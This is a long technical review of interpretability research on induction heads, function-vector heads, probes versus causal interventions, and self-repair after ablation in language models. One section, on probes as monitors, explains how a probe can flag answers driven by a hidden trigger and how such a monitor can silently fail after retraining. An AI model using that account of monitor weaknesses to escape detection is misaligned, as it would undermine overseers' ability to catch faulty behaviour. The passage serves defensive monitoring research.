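Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes that token more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines these heads by two properties they show on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one. In copying, its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens are useful because the model can't predict them from anything it learned in training.

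The induction score measures prefix matching alone. Researchers give the model a sequence of $N$ tokens twice in a row and average the weight that each token in the second copy puts on the token after its first occurrence:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

For the text A B C A B C, the score is the average of two attention weights, from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. A head could score 1 and still write nothing useful to the residual stream.

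Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the same text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this improvement. They had no ablations for their largest models, but induction heads formed in those models during the same short stretch of training when in-context learning abruptly improved. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, and described the evidence for this as correlational.

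### Removing the heads with the highest scores

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored every head, then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs over other text. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

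In one task, the prompt contained four-letter sequences, with sequences such as "X H X H" labelled "Foo" and random ones labelled "Bar". In another, the labels distinguished pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). The table gives accuracy after ten labelled examples, in percent. Guessing would give 50.

| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
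|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten heads lowered Llama-3-8B's performance on the letter task most of the way to chance. The effects were similar on more ordinary tasks. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of ten examples in the prompt by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

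Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern. They stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind, so the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. Blocking this in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 58.7% in Llama-3-8B and 61.2% in InternLM2-20B. InternLM2-20B's accuracy was lower than when the heads were removed.

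This is more specific evidence than ablation because it ties the damage to particular positions the heads attend to, but it doesn't establish what the heads do with the information there. The blocked positions include the labels, and a head that inferred the rule from the examples might need them as much as one that copied. Crosbie and Shutova call the score a proxy and note that ablating these heads can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

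Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used a task much closer to the definition of an induction head. Their prompts showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the correct next one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this rate fell from 0.98 to 0.28 when they removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, and to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads.

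Other comparisons in the study were less clear. With 25 heads removed from the base version of Llama, the figure was 0.54 when the heads were induction heads and 0.46 when they were random. With 100 removed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.25 for induction heads and 0 for random ones. The random heads came from outside the top 300 by induction score, but not necessarily from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth may explain some of the differences.

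The scores are also puzzling. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in its close predecessor scored 0.3 or more. The groups used different test sequences, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. They may not have ranked heads by the same quantity.

### Function-vector heads

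The ablations show that heads with high induction scores matter for in-context learning, but not that they matter because they perform induction. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) considered whether some of these heads may matter because they also signal to the rest of the model which task to do.

Earlier work had found heads whose outputs seem to represent a task. Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold", "tall: short" and eight more pairs of opposites, then a new word. Researchers average a head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer reveal the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the model now becomes more likely to give the opposite of the new word, the head carries something that helps to specify the task. Researchers call it a function-vector head.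 Its score for a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$\text{FV score}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\ h := \bar h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for that task. Unlike the induction score, this score comes from an intervention.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In seven of the 12, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will also remove many function-vector heads.

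They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. At first, as in Crosbie and Shutova's results, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they repeated the experiment and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

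The comparison is somewhat biased toward function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on answers in 26 tasks of the same general kind as most of the test tasks, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. Better results from the heads chosen by intervention are therefore to be expected. The induction score still did poorly in the larger models, because it was meant to identify the heads that drive in-context learning and mostly identified heads that the models didn't need.

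Sparing function-vector heads from ablation also doesn't show which property of a head affects performance. If a head both performs induction and represents the task, sparing it preserves both functions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result shows that induction heads with low function-vector scores matter little on these tasks, unless other heads made up for their loss.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to how in-context learning is measured. When they measured it as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which induction heads predict well, whereas a prompt with ten pairs of opposites repeats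 the format but not the answer. The tasks Crosbie and Shutova used fall between these cases, because the correct label has already appeared several times in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads, so it is unclear how much of the damage in Llama-3-8B came from losing induction.

A head's attention pattern can also change during training while the head remains important. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The attention scores alone can't show whether these heads replaced induction with a more effective mechanism or still perform it alongside other operations, so that less of their attention fits the pattern. Yin and Steinhardt prefer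 the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal.

### Training a model to show the pattern

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to create induction heads through the training data. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, and others on the same kind of text mixed with sequences of 20 random tokens, each sequence followed by a copy of itself. Some versions used reversed copies, or a mixture of forward and reversed ones. Models of the same size had the same computing budget.

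At the two smaller sizes, the added sequences made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network and slightly increased their number. But the models were no better at learning from examples than those trained on natural text alone. That might be because the pattern doesn't help, or because the random sequences replaced useful text. At every size, the models trained on the random sequences were worse at predicting ordinary text.

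Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this small. The table shows the percentage change in performance on few-shot tasks such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series.

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | With forward copies: induction heads removed | With forward copies: random heads removed |
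|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained only on natural text lost more performance when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can strengthen the signature of a mechanism without making the model depend on it. They suggest that the copied sequences created several redundant induction heads.

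The paper's numbers support this less firmly than it implies. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones is 10.4 points for the model trained on natural text and 14.1 points for the one trained with forward copies, so accounting for the control reverses the order of the two models. At 1 billion, the model trained on natural text did depend more on its induction heads, but it also had the stronger induction pattern. Only the smallest size is left as support, and there removing random heads improved performance by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise.

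The same experiment better supports the idea that induction heads matter in small models. Removing them did more harm than removing random heads in all 12 comparisons, which covered three model sizes and four kinds of training data. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results, since Sabry and Belz studied no model above a billion parameters and didn't exclude function-vector heads from removal.

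### A null result in a model of cells

Biologists have made similar inferences from attention in Transformers trained on gene activity. In Geneformer, each token is a gene and each input lists the genes active in one cell. Strong attention from one gene to another can look like evidence that one of them regulates the other.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Geneformer's attention weights with experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed gets a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 280 suppressed genes, attention weights from layer 13 scored 0.704, and the correlation between the suppressed gene's activity and the other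 gene's activity scored 0.703. Simple properties of the individual genes, such as how much their activity varied from cell to cell, together scored 0.895, and adding attention weights to them did not improve the score.

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, and zeroed the highest-ranked ones. The AUROC was 0.704 with 5 or 10 heads removed, 0.703 with 20, and 0.701 with 50, none significantly different from the original 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly, to 0.697, and Kendiukhov concludes from this that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the random control is too inconsistent to support that comparison.

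The null result is also narrower than it looks. After each ablation, Kendiukhov calculated the AUROC from Geneformer's attention weights, not its predictions. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly unchanged. This would happen if the weights came from layer 13, because later components can't affect them. The match with known regulation was strongest in the late layers, so many of the removed heads probably couldn't have changed the score whatever they did. The experiment also has no positive control, such as heads known to carry regulatory information whose removal lowers the score. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the negative results could therefore reflect the test rather than the model.

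The finding that attention adds nothing to simple gene statistics doesn't have this problem. It counts against using the weights to predict which genes will respond. It doesn't show whether Geneformer needs the heads for its own predictions, but one of Kendiukhov's checks suggests that it does use them. Forcing ten of the "regulatory" heads to spread their attention evenly over all genes changed the model's output about 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads.

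## Does a model use the information that a probe can read?

An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what that information is. Probes give evidence about the content by testing whether an activation contains a particular fact about the input. Researchers have often gone further and taken a successful probe as evidence that the model uses the fact, or uses it in the layer where the probe works best.

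### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. They run the model on several thousand sentences, save the layer's activation $h$ for each one, and label it. A linear probe estimates the probability that the subject is plural as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only the direction $w$ and the number $b$, and the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on.

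Nothing in this procedure involves the rest of the model. Imagine an activation made of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both 1 when the subject is plural and both −1 when it is singular. Later layers choose the verb by computing

$$\text{score} = 3h_1 + 0\cdot h_2,$$

and a positive score produces a plural verb. A probe on either number is always right. Setting $h_2$ to zero changes nothing, while setting $h_1$ to zero leaves the model with no preference between "lock" and "locks". A probe that received both numbers would normally give them equal weight, so its weights wouldn't reveal the difference either.

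A linear probe can also miss information that a model does use. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ stood for two unrelated facts, an MLP could compute whether they matched, but no linear probe could exceed 75% accuracy on this. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Decodability is necessary only if the probe can read information in the form the model stores it.

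An early worry was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity. If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. High selectivity supports the claim that the model's representations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

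Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read. They removed that information from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the information.

### Counting objects in an image

More recent experiments compare probes with interventions layer by layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model takes its answer from CLS after the last layer. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. They then trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens,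 and replaced the activations of the same kinds of token with those from images with different counts.

| Token | Middle layers: probe | Middle layers: patching | Final layers: probe | Final layers: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patch containing an object | Weak | Changes the answer | Above 90% | No effect |
| CLS | Above 90% | No effect | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

The architecture explains the results for the final layers. Once the last attention heads have run, nothing reads the object tokens, so they are like $h_2$ in the example. In the middle layers, CLS already holds the count, but Huang and Chang suggest that later heads keep writing information from the object tokens to CLS, which overrides the patch.

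The result for the middle-layer object tokens is more surprising. Huang and Chang took a square that appeared in both images and copied its activation from the image with two objects into the image with one. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the image, yet the probe could barely read the count from it.

Further patches suggest why. When the source image had three objects and the other image had one, copying the shared object's activation raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The tokens seem to carry a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, and a probe that must choose among ten exact counts is poorly suited to finding it. The probe may also have had too little data, with about 750 training images for 768 dimensions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe for one property can miss a related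 property that affects the model's answer, but weaker evidence that a model can use information that no probe could find.

### The expertise of a conversation partner

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a similar mismatch in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model write 28 conversations between two people planning a study, with levels of expertise ranging from school student to professor. Nobody states any credentials, so a reader has to infer each person's level. A probe on the activation just before each reply read the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing. By layer 40, the probe did little better than chance.

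Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one person's expertise and added the difference between their activations to the activations of one conversation. They measured how far this moved the output of a probe on the last layer from one level of expertise towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was 0.01 when they intervened at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. They conclude that the model represents expertise well before that representation affects its output.

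The rise with depth probably isn't specific to expertise. The patch added the difference between two activations to the second one, which produces the first, so it carried over everything that distinguished the two conversations at that point. After a late patch, few layers remain to change the result, so the last layer is bound to look like the source. After an early patch, later heads can copy the original information again from unpatched tokens. Okamoto and Sarti's control was a random vector of the same length, which doesn't test this explanation. A patch between two conversations with the same levels of expertise would test it, much like the control that exposed the mistake about Quirke's clock-time heads. The last-layer probe is also a doubtful measure, because partner expertise is hard to read in the later layers.

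One of their results was measured without the probe. Patches in late layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. This result counts against choosing layer 8 as the place to intervene just because the probe works best there.

In Chameleon-7B, a more restricted probe gave a better indication of where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe using all 4,096 dimensions was at ceiling in every layer, so it didn't show where an intervention would work. A probe limited to a single direction did well only from the first layer to about layer 15. It was perfect at layer 5, where intervening along the same direction had its largest effect, but it didn't distinguish layer 5 from neighbouring layers. In a second model, BAGEL, a direction that a probe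 could read had no causal effect.

### Matching brackets

Experiments on large models are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows which quantities the model needs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task where this is clear. A sequence such as "([{}])" is valid if every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the top of the stack. It could also track depth (how many brackets are open) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure).

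Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on sequences with at least 20 types of bracket. The basic models were 98.2% to 100% accurate on pairs at least ten positions apart. Probes could read both depth and distance from the residual stream. The top of the stack was visible in the second layer's attention pattern, where each closing bracket put about 98% or more of its attention on its partner.

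Removing the depth directions from the stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions had almost none. When Sharma and colleagues instead stopped the head from attending to the top of the stack, accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position. Results were similar in a model trained to match verbs to their subjects, where blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

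These results show that the attention link is essential, but they are less clear about depth and distance because the interventions were so different. Blocking the link cuts off the route by which the bracket's type reaches the prediction, while removing a few directions leaves most of the activation intact. A closer comparison would remove the top bracket's identity from the stream in the same way that depth and distance were removed.

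As a useful control, Sharma and colleagues removed random directions, which did substantial damage, so the intervention was large enough to matter. Removing the same number of distance directions did very little. But when they intervened on the vectors from which the head computes its attention, they found that depth and distance help to determine where it attends, so the model probably does use them. The ablations rule out only that its predictions depend on those directions at the point where the researchers removed them.

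### Taking a truth probe apart

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the parts of the direction that help the probe may not be the parts that cause the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

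The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, when chance would give about 2. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three sets of features:

- Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%.
- Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%. It shifted the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did.
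- Removing random features changed the answer for 1%.

The model went on answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

The comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Random features still changed only 1%, so alignment with the probe evidently helps identify features that affect the answer.

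A better way of using the probe to choose features closed much of the gap. Alignment ignores how strongly a feature fires, so Tiwari and colleagues trained a second method to pick the features that contribute most to the probe's readings on real inputs. Removing 16 of these changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 most closely aligned features. Part of the mistake was to judge importance from weights without considering when they have an effect, as with the virtual weights in the one-layer language model.

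Probing and intervention agree more closely in a study of logical reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports that models represent the validity of an argument and the plausibility of its content along similar directions. Pushing activations along the plausibility direction biased the models' judgments of validity. Models in which the two directions were more closely aligned also tended to confuse the two concepts more, so the geometry of the activations did predict behaviour. However, the intervention shows only that the plausibility direction can affect judgments of validity, not that it normally does.

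### Whether better probe scores go with better grammar

A probe score could still measure what a model can do, even if it doesn't locate the mechanism. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to recover which word in a sentence depends on which, and scored each by the share of links it got right. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

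None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, two of the probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on one, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and the third probe's scores predicted none. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

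Probe scores may still have weak predictive value, but the study is evidence against using them in place of a test. The best of the three overall results corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The models also came from three architecture families, and Agarwal and colleagues had to score sentences differently in some of them, which may have added noise.

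The results within models are harder to dismiss. For difficult sentences, the researchers checked whether a probe had found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of four tests, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of these sentences in most models. Two unrelated events that each happen half the time would match 50% of the time. Since the study involved no interventions, it can't show that the models don't use sentence structure. A model may represent the structure correctly, use it, and fail for some other reason.

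### When removing information changes nothing

Several of these arguments depend on ablations that had little effect. Someone who thinks the model does use the information can reply that the ablation left some of it behind, or that the model had another copy.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such interventions work. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and tried to change how its activations represented the number of the subject, "boy", without changing how they represented the number of the other noun, "keys". Separate probes, which they trained on different data, checked the result. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target. For a method that tries to remove a property with two possible values, it is

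$$\text{completeness} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5\rvert,$$

where $p$ is the checking probe's probability for "plural" after the intervention. A perfect removal leaves the probe at 0.5 and scores 1. Selectivity here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's: it measures how little the probe's reading of the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change.

The table shows four of the methods at the last layer, each at the setting that best balanced the two scores.

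| Method | What it tries to do | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove the property | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Remove the property | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Swap singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Swap singular and plural | 0.89 | 0.40 |

INLP trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes each activation to the other side of the probe's decision boundary. At most settings, AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. Someone who tried only INLP could have underestimated how much BERT's answers depended on the information those probes had found. But even a perfect removal would lower accuracy less than a perfect swap, because it should leave the model guessing rather than consistently wrong.

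INLP could get a completeness of 0.33 even if it left no information about the subject. That score corresponds to a checking probe that still favours one answer with a probability of about 83%, whether or not the answer is correct. A probe that gave "plural" that probability for every sentence would get the same score. Canby and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that the checking probes weren't trained on activations without grammatical number, and no ordinary English sentence would produce them. Training a new probe on the altered activations would test more directly whether the information is still there.

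The best method isn't settled either. The first version of the study favoured linear methods in the last layers, but in the version Canby and colleagues published in 2025, nonlinear methods were almost always more reliable. All the methods still traded off completeness and selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method that achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and balanced the two goals better than three older methods in nearly every test.

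An ablation that also damages unrelated information can make an unused property look important. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that the ablation method INLP makes random changes to activations along with the intended ones. Their alternatives, mean projection and LEACE, are meant to remove the target property with fewer unintended changes.

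A model can hold two copies of the same information and use both. Removing one copy may then leave the answer unchanged, even if the removal is complete and affects nothing else, as with the two heads that each favoured "Mary".

An ablation with no effect is therefore stronger evidence that the model doesn't use a property when a new probe can no longer read that property anywhere later components could get it, and when the same procedure changes behaviour when researchers apply it to something the model is known to need. The bracket experiments only partly meet these conditions. Sharma and colleagues showed that removing other directions did harm, but they report a near-zero effect for distance only from removing a small number of directions, so some information about distance may have remained.

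### Probes as monitors

Defenders of proxy metrics point out that a monitor doesn't have to read what drives the model's behaviour. In the two-number example, a probe on $h_2$ predicts the verb perfectly, although the model doesn't use $h_2$.

A probe is sometimes useful as a monitor because the model isn't acting on the information the probe reads. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes probes that turn activations into simple statements. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes should output that Greg works as a nurse. If bias or a hidden trigger leads the model to answer otherwise, the mismatch with the probes' output is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

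The distinction between reading and use becomes important when the inputs or the model change. Further training could alter $h_2$ without affecting any of the model's answers, so training would not preserve its relationship to the verb. If that relationship changed, the monitor would fail while the model behaved as before. A change in $h_1$ would be more likely to also change the model's behaviour. A probe may also have learned something incidental from the start. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which highly accurate probes turned out to be responding to the format of the task.

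If a probe becomes more accurate as a model trains, the information it reads doesn't necessarily have more influence on the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B at successive training checkpoints. A probe became steadily better at reading an association between items in the prompt, but the study found no clear trend in how closely the representation of that association aligned with the activation directions that most affected the output. The study compared few checkpoints, so it could easily have missed a moderate trend.

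Developers can check whether a model depends on a probe's direction by projecting it out. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, they replace each activation with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d,$$

and see whether the behaviour becomes less common. This catches mistakes that steering, or pushing activations along the direction, can miss. Suppose again that later layers read only $h_1$, and that a probe has found the direction $d = (0.28, 0.96)$, which lies mostly along $h_2$. For a plural subject, $h$ is (1, 1):

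- Detection works perfectly, because $h\cdot d$ is 1.24 for plural subjects and −1.24 for singular ones.
- Steering also works. Subtracting $5d$ changes $h_1$ from 1 to −0.4, so the model produces a singular verb.
- Projecting out $d$ leaves $h_1$ at about 0.65, so the verb stays plural.

Adding a large enough vector along almost any direction that overlaps with $h_1$ will change the model's answer. Projection removes only the component already present in the activation, and it shows that the model can answer without this direction.

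Developers could repeat the check each time they retrain a model, but it has the same weaknesses as other removal tests. Later components might restore the missing signal, and the model might store the property in a form that no single direction captures. A passing threshold that works for refusals in a few models may not suit other models or behaviours. A monitor that fails the check may still predict well on familiar inputs. Its developers could then keep it, but they would have reason to retest it on new examples after every round of training.

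## Does a small ablation effect mean a small role?

A component may contribute more to a model's answers than the small effect of deleting it suggests, because later components respond to the ablation and may make up for part of the loss. Researchers noticed this because ablation results kept differing from those of another measure of importance that takes less compute.

### Direct and total effects

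The cheaper way is direct logit attribution. Researchers read off a component's own term, $\text{output}_c\cdot u_w$, in the sum that makes up the right answer's logit, where $u_w$ is that answer's column of the unembedding. The final normalisation complicates this slightly, because it divides the whole stream by its size before the unembedding. Researchers usually hold that divisor, $\sigma$, at its value from the normal run, so that the components' contributions still add up:

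$$\text{direct effect}_c = \frac{\text{output}_c\cdot u_w}{\sigma}.$$

Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the response of later components.

A component's total effect is larger than its direct effect when it works mainly through other components. In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect the repeated name don't write the answer, but the name mover heads that do write it depend on their output. A component acting at an earlier token has no direct effect on the final prediction, because only attention heads can carry its output to the last position.

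Ablating a component has a smaller total effect when another component acts as a backup. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later head B normally adds 0.5 but adds 2.5 when A is removed. Together they normally add 3.5. Removing A leaves 2.5, so the logit falls by only 1, although A's direct effect is 3. Removing B alone lowers the logit by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. Ablating the heads one at a time would therefore account for only 1.5 of the 3.5 logits. Neither 3 nor 1 is a full description of A's role, which also includes how B's output depends on A's.

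### The Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw this pattern in 2022, when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small and found that other heads began doing the same job. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token. For every attention layer and MLP, they calculated the direct effect on that logit, then ablated the layer by substituting its outputs from 15 other prompts.

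In most layers and on most prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes what a layer writes and may also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the layers after it. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the leading token, which the researchers call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation.

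In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect was most closely related to the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in that response. The name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads, fits that layer worst, because almost all of the response there came from MLPs erasing less.

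Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

### Causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the direct effect that an ablation removes minus the drop in the logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

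Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, on average, on the tokens where their direct effects were largest. But the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head raised the right answer's logit.

Some of this happens without any later head or MLP responding. A head that favours the right answer usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it therefore makes the stream shorter, and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever is left. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ is the divisor after it, the logit of a token changes by

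$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The magnification adds 0.3 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise treating this as a rough indication, because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

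Another part of self-repair comes from small sets of MLP neurons that erase some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 towards an answer and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head lowers the total by only 0.3, because the neuron's response disappears too. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, which may be one reason self-repair is so irregular.

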